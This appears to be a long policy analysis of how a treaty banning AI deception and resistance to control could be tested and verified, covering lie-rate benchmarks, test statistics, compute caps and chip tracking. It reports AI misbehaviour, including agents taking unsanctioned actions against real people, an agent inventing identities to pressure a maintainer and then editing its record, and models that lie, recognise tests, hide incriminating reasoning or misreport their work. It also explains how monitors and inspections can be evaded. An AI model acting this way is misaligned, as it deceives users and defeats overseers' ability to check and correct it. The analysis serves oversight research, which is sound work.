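In early 2025 Ren and colleagues found lie rates ranging from 27 per cent for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 per cent for xAI's Grok 2. Models trained with more computation knew more facts but did not lie less. Scores have risen a good deal since. On 24 October 2026 the top two honesty scores on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which is based on 500 unpublished questions, were about 96 per cent, meaning that the best models still lied on about one pressured question in 25. These scores overstate how honest the models are, because a model that evades the question,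 or has no consistent belief, counts as not having lied. Such responses make up roughly 25 to 35 per cent of the total.

A treaty examiner could adopt the method but not the headline score. About 27 per cent of the questions on Scale Labs' list give the model facts in its instructions and encourage it to tell the user something else. The sample clause covers these because it applies to information a system has "received or retrieved". It does not cover another 21 per cent, which concern well-known facts that the model learned in training. MASK also does not test for deception by omission, so an assistant that said only "The bank received your transfer order on Monday" would pass.

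One developer, xAI, adopted a framework in August 2025 that sets a limit of 50 per cent for its own models on MASK. A critic on the forum LessWrong called this threshold "comically bad" in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. The critic reports that a week later xAI announced a programming model, Grok Code Fast 1, that lied on 71.9 per cent of questions. One reason xAI gave for releasing it was that it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the rate for the version that reasons before answering is 49 per cent.

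The rate then fell quickly, but the test changed as well. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gives 27 per cent on a "modified version" of MASK. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* gives 1.9 per cent, and 0.67 per cent for the earlier Grok 4.5, on a version that no longer counts a false statement as a lie when the model is obviously playing a role. This correction is sensible in principle, since the sample clause also exempts role-play. But the clause exempts a fiction only if the person addressed requested it, while xAI's grading depends on whether the model is aware of playing a part. A message that a model sends to a real person while playing a con artist might therefore pass xAI's test and violate the clause. Because xAI reports Grok 4.5 and 4.6 only under the new grading, outsiders cannot tell how much of the fall came from more honest models. A treaty that sets a permitted rate must therefore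 also fix the questions and the grading rules, or developers could meet the rate by changing the test.

xAI's framework (2026), which took effect on 30 June, no longer gives a figure in its passages on loss of control. It refers instead to "a set of benchmarks" that the company reviews regularly.

### How many runs a limit requires

Suppose the regulator sees no violation in n runs. If the true violation rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of a clean result is (1 − p)^n. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, she can rule out any rate that would produce a clean result less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate she cannot rule out therefore satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Since ln(0.05) ≈ −3 and ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p, that rate is about 3/n.

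A hundred clean runs thus rule out only rates above about 3 per cent. The regulator needs about 30,000 clean runs to show that the assistant misleads fewer than one customer in 10,000. She needs about 47,000 runs in all to support the same conclusion if she sees one violation. OpenAI's simulation suggests that a large developer can afford tests on this scale, at least when each task is short.

Systems that comply by a modest margin would often fail the test. An assistant that misleads one customer in 20,000, half the permitted rate, would complete 30,000 runs without a violation only about 22 per cent of the time. Developers would have to aim far below the limit or pay for a longer test.

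Grading errors weaken the test further. Ren and colleagues' automated grading agreed with human labels on 86.4 per cent of 150 examples. This is accurate enough to tell a model that lies half the time from one that rarely lies, but not to find one violation in 10,000. If a grader wrongly flags 1 per cent of 30,000 transcripts, people can read the 300 false alarms and dismiss them. Missed violations are more serious because nobody looks at those transcripts again. If the grader misses half of all violations, 30,000 apparently clean runs support a limit of only 1 in 5,000. The regulator can estimate how many violations the grader misses by adding transcripts that she knows contain them.

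No number of test runs can show that a system never behaves in a prohibited way, so testing can prove that a system has breached the absolute prohibitions in the sample clause but cannot prove that it complies with them. An examiner can check more directly whether the operator's method of stopping the system works, by trying that method while the system is working on a task it has reason to finish.

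### The UK institute's 122 runs

In July 2026 AISI found violations in a test not designed to look for them. Its *Incident Report*, published in August, describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge that AISI gave to seven models in simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. It invented several identities to pressure a maintainer, who helps decide what enters the project, into accepting the code. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. Scientific American reports that AISI called this its clearest example of an agent using sustained and potentially deceptive behaviour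 against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

Ten runs with violations out of 122 is about 8 per cent. With so few runs, the true rate under these conditions could plausibly be anywhere from 4.5 to 14 per cent (the 95 per cent confidence interval). The rate also differed widely between models. Nine of the ten violations occurred in the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, a rate of 21 per cent (interval 11 to 35). GPT-5.6 Sol had one in 35 runs, or 3 per cent (interval 0.5 to 15). The other five models had none in a total of 44 runs, so their combined rate is probably below 7 per cent. A regulator could conclude that Mythos 5 did worse than the others in this test, but not that any of the seven models stays within the limit.

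Even these wide intervals are too narrow, because the calculation assumes that the runs are independent. One agent left behind accounts, materials and instructions for using them, which later agents found and used. One agent's misconduct could therefore make misconduct by later agents more likely.

AISI's test conditions were also unusual. It gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It did not tell the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear solvable only by going outside its scope, though some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve it as intended. The 8 per cent rate therefore applies to a difficult hacking exercise with few restraints. The rate at a bank's help desk may be thousands of times lower, and the test provides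 no way to calculate it.

The sample clause would still apply to what happened. Misleading the maintainer would count towards the permitted rate, and the exemption for tests would not cover it, because the effects reached people outside the test.

### Why a clean result may mislead

AI systems can recognise when they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. A test may therefore show that a system knows how to behave without showing that it will behave that way elsewhere, as a driving candidate may stop at red lights only because the examiner is in the car. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent over one training run. Transformer describes GPT-6 Astra as "remarkably aware of being evaluated", which raises the concern that it behaved well in OpenAI's tests in order to pass them.

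If examiners could identify every run in which the system recognised the test, they could discard those runs and add more. If the system recognised the test in 20.6 per cent of runs, they would need about 38,000 runs instead of 30,000. But they would probably discard many of the most tempting situations, because those are also the most suspicious. Examiners can also miss cases, since they can identify only those in which the system mentions its suspicion. Grok 4.20 did so 9 per cent of the time in xAI's audit, and xAI acknowledges that this figure does not rule out awareness that the model never expressed. The formula 3/n limits only the rate of violations in tests, so a larger n does not help if the system behaves differently outside them.

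Tests can also exaggerate the danger, because an agent that believes real people are fictional may do things to them that it would not do in ordinary use. AISI cannot say to what extent the agent that deceived the maintainer thought it was in a fictional scenario. This is a reason to make tests realistic rather than simply assume that every result understates the danger.

Examiners have relied heavily on the reasoning that many models write out before they act. METR used it to work out why the agents attacked Hugging Face. This evidence is becoming less reliable. Transformer reports that, according to OpenAI, Astra is much harder to monitor than earlier models and can manipulate its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information. If so, a transcript with no suspicious thoughts proves little. Examiners would do better to compare a system's reports with the logs of its actions, which is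 another argument for a prohibition based on acts and records.

Developers also change systems after testing them. xAI gave outside testers an early version of Grok 4.20, while most of its own published results describe the version it released. Changing only a system's instructions can alter its behaviour. In xAI's audit, Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse in 18 per cent of the scenarios in which it worked as an agent, but in 32 per cent when its standing instructions were replaced with ones that encouraged misuse. OpenAI has trained Astra so that it can become more cautious with users flagged as potentially high risk, so an examiner's account may not get the same behaviour as a customer's. An approval should therefore cover a model together with its instructions, tools and safeguards, and lapse when any of these changes substantially.

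A sample of ordinary work may contain none of the rare situations in which resistance would matter. In *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a reviewer on LessWrong objects to broad claims about a model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend) that are based on tests of ordinary tasks. The objection is fair when the limit concerns stop orders, but weaker when it concerns false statements to customers, because those occur in ordinary conversations.

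### Evaluators, safety cases and monitoring

One remedy is to place outside evaluators inside the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed this in September 2026 and committed his company to it. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. These evaluators can test models that the public never sees, read internal logs, and notice when a developer changes a model after its test.

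But their access should not depend on an invitation, as METR's did after the July break-in. After years of working beside the same engineers, they may also start to share the engineers' view of which risks are worth taking. It would help if a regulator appointed and paid them, and if they could report to it without the company's consent. They also need supervision. At AISI, nobody had set up live monitoring of the test, so the misconduct went on from 25 to 28 July, until the institute's general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic.

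Another remedy is to require a safety case in addition to a score. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers took an interest in them. A safety case for the bank's assistant might claim that it misleads fewer than one customer in 10,000 about a transfer. The bank would have to support this with further claims, for example that the tested conversations resemble real ones, that the grader misses few violations, that the assistant does not behave better when it recognises a test, and that customers will get the same version. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, and a critic can challenge the weakest one directly.

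The weakest claim in a safety case would currently usually be that the model does not recognise when it is being tested. Nobody can yet show convincingly that a capable model has no unspoken awareness of a test. A safety case is useful for showing that this evidence is missing, but it does not supply it. The developer also writes the safety case and has a strong incentive to stress favourable evidence. A regulator without the staff to challenge the document might approve a well-written case despite weak evidence.

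Monitoring after release avoids part of the problem, because customers' real conversations are not a test. It also provides far more data. An assistant that handles a million conversations a day and misleads the customer in one of every 10,000 does so 100 times a day. An examiner who graded a random sample of 30,000 conversations from one day would have as many runs as the whole pre-release test, without having to invent any scenarios.

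Someone must then read private conversations, or let a program read them. Relying on complaints would miss most cases, since people who have been deceived often don't know it. xAI (2025) noted in its earlier framework that the private nature of most AI use limits what third-party reports can reveal. Monitoring also finds a violation only after it has happened. That may be acceptable for a wrong answer about a transfer, which the bank can correct, but much less so for an agent that has escaped its restrictions, unless someone can stop it quickly.

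OpenAI appears to have become faster at noticing what its agents are doing since July, when it took 11 days. On 20 September, according to Mint, monitoring raised an alert 15 minutes after an agent in training got round a restriction on internet access. The company stopped the run about two and a half hours later, which is still long enough for an agent to do a great deal.

Monitoring is probably the best of these remedies for false statements to customers, with a test before release to keep the worst systems off the market. Embedded evaluators and a safety case matter more for resistance to control, because the dangerous situations are rare and may arise before release.

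### Who should carry the burden of proof

In a test of 30,000 runs, the burden of proof can decide the outcome. If the developer must show that its system's violation rate is below 1 in 10,000, it fails after a single violation. A regulator who must show that the rate is above 1 in 10,000 needs at least seven violations to reach the same level of confidence. With one to six violations, neither side can prove its case, so the side with the burden of proof loses.

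There is a good argument for putting the burden of proof on developers, who have the model, the logs and the computers. If a regulator had to prove a violation, a company that tested little would be safer from enforcement than one that tested thoroughly and kept records. Developers already promise in their own frameworks to assess risks before release, but they also judge the results. xAI, for instance, will release a model only if the risks "are determined to be acceptable", and it makes that determination itself.

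No developer can prove a rate of zero or an absence of hidden awareness, which is the main objection here and to the OECD.AI essay's demand for proof in advance. A strict regulator could therefore ban any system she disliked, and a large company could afford 30,000 runs of a long task more easily than a small one. These are reasons to ask for evidence that developers can produce, such as a rate below a stated figure in situations that someone else has chosen, and a stop mechanism that works in front of an examiner. They are weaker reasons for allowing a system onto the market when nobody knows how it behaves.

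However, a regulator that wants to fine a company, or a state that accuses another of breaking the treaty, should have to prove the violation. Otherwise, one government could accuse another's developers without evidence and demand that they clear themselves. A system's failure to qualify for release would not by itself prove that anyone had broken the law.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

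OpenAI has applied a test of this general kind to itself. On 28 September 2026 it said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour in the model than in its predecessor, including failures to report accurately what it had and had not done. The model also sometimes went ahead with work without asking permission, and it tried to use outside tools when this might be unsafe.

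These are close to the behaviours the sample clause addresses. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on describing its work to the user. Mint reports that the model had become less "lazy" about difficult tasks, and Jain described a trade-off between this persistence and keeping the model from unsafe or unauthorised action.

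The decision is evidence that a developer can measure such behaviour and will sometimes accept a commercial cost because of what it finds. OpenAI announced it one day before its annual developers' conference, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. The announcement followed two months of incidents and public criticism, so it does not show what the company would do under less pressure. Another developer, xAI, had released a model well above its own limit.

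Outsiders can check very little of this. In the statements that the press quoted, Jain gave no rate, number of runs or figure for the standard the system had to meet. OpenAI chose the situations, graded the results and set that standard. It had done much the same in August, when, according to its *Path to Astra*, it restarted a large training run after meeting new safety and security requirements. Outsiders can see that GPT-6.1 Astra is not on sale, but not whether OpenAI's staff use it. OpenAI says its governance framework covers systems used only internally "in some cases", while the sample clause would cover all of them.

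The next models will be easier to examine. InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects to use the base of GPT-6.1 Astra for further training and new models in the GPT-6 series. Once one of these is on sale, an outsider can give it programming tasks whose checks fail and compare its reports with the logs. An outsider can also run MASK, which has 1,000 public questions and a free implementation from AISI. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* describes this as feasible for one person in five weeks.

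Such tests would show whether the new model misreports its work, but not whether OpenAI had lowered its passing standard to release the model. To check that, a regulator would need the standard, the test situations and the grading rules before the company ran its test, and the total number of runs and violations afterwards.

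## Deciding which systems are covered, and when to cap computing power instead

The sample clause applies to anyone who runs a general-purpose AI system, including a student with a small downloaded model on her laptop. She can keep a way to switch it off, but she can't pay for 30,000 test runs or write a safety case. A treaty therefore needs a trigger, meaning a fact about a system or its developer that determines who must test, report and admit examiners.

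The rules can't use behaviour to decide which systems they cover, because a regulator would have to test every system to learn which ones to test. Drafters instead choose something easier to measure that tends to accompany the danger, much as a building code may require sprinklers above a certain height without assessing each building's fire risk. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), gives criteria for a workable measure. A state department must review the law's definitions every year and consider whether developers can tell before training that the rules will apply, how simple it is to determine whether they apply, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

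Training compute, the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model, does well on all three counts. It is measured in FLOPs, the individual arithmetic operations that chips perform to adjust the model's parameters, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour. A developer knows the approximate total beforehand because it has to book the chips, and outsiders can estimate it from the number of chips and how long they ran. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds that few companies make the chips and that particular buyers can be excluded. Larger training runs have also generally produced more capable models.

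### The thresholds in force

The EU's AI Act uses two compute thresholds. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate outputs such as language. Its developer must document the model and comply with copyright law. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Commission's *Article 51* presumes that the model has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that developers may contest this presumption. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, according to the text of the Act published by the law firm Hannes Snellman, and must assess and reduce risks that include loss of control. The Commission has had power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

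California's threshold is 10^26 FLOP, including any later training that the developer adds. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the same figure appeared in a Biden administration executive order that has since been rescinded. A company that crosses the threshold is a frontier developer. It must publish a short report on each new model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If its annual revenue also exceeds 500 million dollars, it must publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. The duty to report on internal use is important for a treaty on control because an unreleased prototype led the July break-in.

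None of these thresholds prohibits training a model, and all of them soon become outdated. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher EU threshold to ease the burden on local firms. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April 2026 observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 FLOP within months, and the Commission had not committed to a change. The threshold in the official text was still 10^25 FLOP in late July.

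Whether a computing-power threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the computing power used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold each year, so a threshold meant to single out the most advanced models has to rise. But developers need less computing power each year to reach a given capability, so a threshold meant to catch every model above a fixed level of danger has to fall.

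### Capability, users and revenue

Article 51 also covers a model with high-impact capabilities regardless of its training compute, and the Commission can designate one on its own initiative. Capabilities are closer than compute to what people fear, but nobody can measure them until the model exists, and a model that underperforms in tests might not be covered. The Act's standard is also relative, because the definition on artificialintelligenceact.eu describes high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A model could therefore drop below the standard because its competitors improved, without becoming safer.

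Another possible trigger is the number of users. When deciding whether to designate a model, the Commission presumes that it has a high market impact if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, propose that larger providers report how many people use each model every month. They are mainly concerned about bias and misinformation, which even a mediocre model can spread if enough people rely on it. They accept that wide use alone does not plausibly cause a catastrophe, but think its harms are almost certainly happening already.

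The argument for covering systems based on their number of users applies well to everyday deception, because the same rate of misleading statements affects more people as a model gains users. But the number of users is a poor trigger for rules on resistance to control, because a prototype inside a laboratory has almost none.

Revenue mostly indicates whether a company can afford the paperwork. A new company with billions in investment and no sales would fall into California's lighter tier, no matter how powerful its model was. Revenue therefore works better as a second condition for expensive duties than as the only one.

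A treaty on deception and control could use several triggers. The absolute prohibitions in the sample clause can apply to everyone. Systems with more than a set number of users should be tested against the permitted rate of misleading statements, and those trained with more than a set amount of compute should be tested for resistance to control, starting before release. A regulator should also be able to designate a system that falls below both thresholds. California's legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risk in future.

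### A treaty that caps training

A treaty can also limit compute itself. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which cap the total computation in a training run. Their caps range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference. The lowest cap is in the most detailed draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published in November 2025. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival.

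The draft treaty targets superintelligence, which it defines as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It does not prohibit deception. Models that lie to users appear only as evidence that current training methods don't produce reliably safe agents. A company could keep running a deceptive chatbot it trained before the treaty, because the draft allows existing models to stay in use.

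Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training according to what the resulting system can do, but they argue that nobody can confidently predict this before training. Nobody can be certain how a model will act in situations unlike its training either, and regulators and standards bodies have no better method than the companies do. A test that first reveals the danger after training may come too late, because a superintelligence that escaped control could not be recalled. Even if people kept control of a dangerous model, governments would have to police every computer that ran it as well as those that trained new ones.

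The point about prediction is hard to dispute, and it applies to behaviour as well as capability. The rest of the argument depends on how likely catastrophe seems. The paper acknowledges that experts differ, and argues that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify a halt that could last decades. Someone who thinks the chance is one in 10,000, or that superintelligence is many decades away, has much less reason to accept such a halt.

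The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train and would have been illegal. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 by mid-2025, and many of them have open weights, so anyone can download them. The draft separately caps further training of models that predate the treaty at 10^23 FLOP.

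Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need permission, but smaller runs do not. The developer must first submit its code, its data and an estimate of the total computation, and may use only approved techniques. An American and a Chinese inspector must both be present at the site and approve the run in writing.

Within 120 days, each country must also move every cluster of chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared facilities where inspectors can monitor its use. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few private individuals own that many. The draft restricts research that would make powerful AI cheaper to train or easier to hide, allows force against violators as a last resort, and comes with a plan for introducing these measures in stages.

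The United States and China would initially be the only members of the Executive Council in charge. Its decisions would require consensus, so either country could block a change. A technical body would propose new thresholds, and in an emergency its director could impose them for 30 days without the Council's approval. Other states could recommend amendments, but the Council could adopt its own without their votes. Once Washington and Beijing agreed, they could tighten the rules fairly quickly. But to join, countries such as India and France would have to accept limits on their industries that two foreign governments could rewrite. The stated justification is that the arrangement reflects who has power over AI, and that the Council can admit more members.

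### What 16 chips can do

The limit on unmonitored clusters is useful only if small clusters are slow. An H100 performs up to 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training. If a run achieves half of that, 16 chips together perform

16 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.5 ≈ 7.9 × 10^15 FLOP per second.

They need about 15 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where permission is required, and about four years to reach 10^24, where the ban begins. A small company could therefore easily reach the first threshold but would need years to reach the second. Scher and colleagues give 7.3 days and two years because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which the chip performs twice as fast. A drafter should use their figures, since someone breaking the rules would presumably use the faster format.

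Larger hidden clusters are more worrying. On the slower assumption, 100 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in about eight months and 1,000 chips in 23 days. The authors think a cluster of 10,000 chips would probably be easy to find and one below 100 quite difficult, but they are unsure about 1,000. A cheat would therefore probably do best with a few hundred chips.

### How quickly a cap erodes

These calculations assume that a given amount of computation always produces the same capability, but better training methods achieve more with the same computation. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a training run of 10^24 FLOP three years from now will match one of 10^24 × 3^3 = 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP today, well above the EU's threshold. If they become six times as efficient each year, it will match one of about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, twice California's threshold.

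The lower threshold erodes too. A run of 10^22 FLOP, which needs no permission, will eventually match the 10^24 that the draft now bans.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What a 10^24 run will match after three years, in today's FLOP | Years until a 10^22 run matches 10^24 today |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 × 10^24 | 6.6 |
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10^25 | 4.2 |
| 6 times | 2.2 × 10^26 | 2.6 |
| 10 times | 10^27 | 2.0 |
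| 60 times | 2.2 × 10^29 | 1.1 |

If training becomes three times more efficient each year, then in a little over four years anyone with 16 chips could train the kind of system the treaty was written to prevent in 15 days.

Nobody knows which row is right. Scher and colleagues assume that the computation needed for a fixed performance falls by a factor of three each year, based on a 2024 study of language models by Ho and colleagues. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate that it halves every 8.4 months, with a confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, which is equivalent to a factor of 2.7 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from three to 60. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has the widest range. It compares individual models that reached the same capability with different amounts of computation,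 and finds yearly reductions by factors of two to 400, with a median of about ten, but calls the method "quite unreliable".

Some evidence suggests that a cap would itself slow the erosion. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. Runs of 10^16 FLOP may have gained only about 20-fold over a decade in which others estimated a 22,000-fold gain. This is reassuring about very small runs, but less so about the draft's thresholds, because even 10^22 FLOP is a million times larger. The study also attributes 72 per cent of the gains at 2023 levels of computation (on a logarithmic scale) to one change, the move to the transformer design that language models now use. A yearly average may therefore give little warning of the next jump.

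The technical body could keep lowering the cap. If training became six times more efficient each year, holding capability at the level that 10^24 operations can produce today would require a cap of about 4.6 × 10^21 after three years, which 16 chips can reach in a week. Inspectors would have to look for even smaller clusters. *The Closing Window* concludes that controlling computation would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip could train a dangerous model. Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, argued in Persuasion in June 2026 that governments should ban superintelligence soon for this reason, while training it still takes an industrial effort that others can see.

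### Objections to a cap

A cap prohibits harmless systems along with dangerous ones. A hospital's diagnostic model above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal even if it could only read scans. A developer can rebut the EU's presumption by showing that its model is harmless, but could not lift the ban that way. The draft would let the technical body exempt self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities it considers safe. This works reasonably well for narrow systems, though an American or Chinese veto could block a competitor's exemption. It does little for a better general-purpose assistant, a drawback the draft accepts on the grounds that dangerous assistants can't be identified in advance.

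The draft also permits small systems that deceive. A bank could train its assistant with less than 10^22 FLOP, and the assistant could routinely mislead customers without anyone breaching the draft. In the draft's defence, such a model can't overthrow anyone, and the draft was never meant to protect bank customers. A treaty meant to protect them needs a rule about behaviour, whether or not it also limits training.

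A more serious objection is that models can improve after training. A finished model performs better during inference, when it is running, if it has more time to reason or produces many answers and picks the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass may take only 10^24 in one that makes heavy use of inference. It also finds that no existing compute threshold attaches any duty to inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes adding weighted logarithms of training and inference compute. But customers decide how long a model runs, so its legal status under this measure could change from one task to the next.

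Developers can also build on someone else's training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original computation. In the EU, anyone who modifies a model becomes responsible as its provider only after using more than a third of the original computation, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, that threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24, more than was used to train DeepSeek-V3. The draft treaty's cap on further training is much stricter, at 10^23 FLOP, but this is still 1 per cent of 10^25, so ordinary fine-tuning of such a model would usually remain legal.

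Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan depends on capability continuing to require large training runs. They also assumed, as of August 2025, that existing models were not obviously capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer just by being run. That was reasonable then, but a treaty signed now would leave far more capable models in use, possibly including some that took part in the July break-in. By Scher and colleagues' reasoning, the treaty would also have to control inference if any of these models could cause a catastrophe simply by running.

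### Whether to restrict research

Efficiency gains can defeat a cap on computing power, so the draft restricts research that would greatly improve general-purpose AI or reduce the computation it needs. It also restricts methods of training across scattered small clusters and work on better AI chips. If the technical body prohibits a line of research, the ban also covers funding, teaching and publishing it. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, remains legal if it does not advance general capabilities.

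The paper calls such restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argues that a halt would fail without them. Steady progress would bring dangerous training within reach of home computers. A sudden discovery could do the same, and an entirely different approach to AI might not need many chips.

A cap on computing power may not be enough on its own, though it may also slow algorithmic progress. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that researchers need chips to run the experiments that develop and check new methods. The cap would probably hold back methods that researchers can test only on large models. It would do less to hold back an idea that a few people can test on ordinary hardware, and the paper notes that such small efforts would also be the hardest to detect.

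Research restrictions have precedents. Since 1946, American law has treated certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. The courts have never settled whether this is constitutional, because in 1979 the government dropped the case that might have decided it. AI research would be harder to confine, since much of the knowledge is already public and an improvement that makes a hospital's model cheaper can also make a dangerous model possible. A government could also use its lists of researchers and their jobs against people it dislikes. One reply is that unrestricted development could concentrate far more power, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. This reply is strong only if superintelligence is near.

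A limit on deception and resistance to control does not need these restrictions. A cap on training loses force as algorithms improve, but a requirement that systems obey an order to stop applies however little computing power was used to train them. Better algorithms would, however, increase the number of developers a regulator has to watch. A drafter should therefore add a cap only to prevent systems that would be too dangerous to build and test at all, and should expect to need limits on research if the cap is to last more than a few years.

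## Checking compliance inside other countries

Suppose the United States and China have both joined a treaty containing the sample clause. An American developer reports that it trained its new model at two declared sites, that the model passed a test of 30,000 conversations, and that customers now use that same model. The Chinese government has no reason to trust this report, and the US government would be just as wary of one from a Chinese developer. Each government needs verification, a way to establish whether the other is keeping the agreement.

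Beijing would have to check that the company has declared all its large computing sites, that the chips there do only permitted work, that the company ran the required test, and that the model in use is the one it tested. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task in much the same way. It points out that a cheat will target the check that is easiest to evade, so the arrangement is only about as reliable as its weakest check.

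### Finding the computing sites

The most dependable way to find AI chips is to track them from the factory. Taiwan's TSMC does most of the advanced packaging for leading AI chips, three firms make their high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines that print their finest circuits. An inspectorate could record each chip at the factory, require owners to report every sale or move, and inspect a random sample to check the records. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that this would be enough for new chips today, partly because governments could halt production at a handful of plants if tracking failed.

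Chips already in use are harder to trace. The same paper cites figures from the research group Epoch AI, which linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Further work could probably trace many of the others, but perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI matched just 15 per cent of the chips to specific buildings, though it looked only for large sites.

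Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with the computing capacity of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and turns nearly all of it into heat. It might fit into a building of 2,000 square metres, where a row of cooling towers would look out of place. One researcher's image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

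Electricity records have a similar limit. They can help inspectors find data centres, which draw high, steady power day and night, while most businesses use less at night. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories also run around the clock, and inspectors can see the records only if the local utility cooperates.

These limits leave room for serious cheating. Under the training-speed assumptions used earlier, a site of 10,000 chips could reach 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, in about 23 days. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that inspectors could not rule out hidden sites of up to 100,000 chips if a government was determined to conceal them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore recommend tracking chips rather than relying on searches for secret buildings. Developers are also getting better at spreading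 one training run over several sites, which makes each site smaller and harder to notice.

At a declared site, inspectors would count the chips, compare them with the register and install cameras to show whether any leave. They could check a random sample of register entries rather than examine every chip. If a company had secretly moved 1,000 of a site's 100,000 chips, a sample of 300 entries would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. Without the cameras, a company could bring the chips back before each visit.

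Remote checks could reduce the number of visits. A chip can store a secret key and use it to sign replies to servers in known places. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within five milliseconds must be within 750 kilometres of the server. But anyone who extracts the key can make another device answer in the chip's place, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could protect their keys from a capable state.

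### Finding out what the chips are doing

Cloud companies already keep some of the records inspectors would need, because they use them to bill customers. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, these records include the type of chips a customer used, for how long, and how much power they drew. An inspector could use them to spot a customer who runs thousands of chips for months. But the customer could hide this by splitting the work among several providers or countries, and a developer with its own data centres would be supplying records about itself.

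A stronger method is to repeat part of the training. The developer saves its code, its data and regular snapshots of the model as it trains. The inspector picks a few intervals between snapshots at random, reruns the training from the earlier snapshot on the same data, and checks whether the result is close to the later one. A careful cheat might still forge records that pass, so the inspector needs further tests to detect forgeries.

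The two sides also need a computer they both trust for this. Baker and colleagues suggest a small cluster that the inspector supplies and operates inside a room the developer guards. The inspector would know that nobody had tampered with the machines, and the developer would know that nobody had carried its model out of the room.

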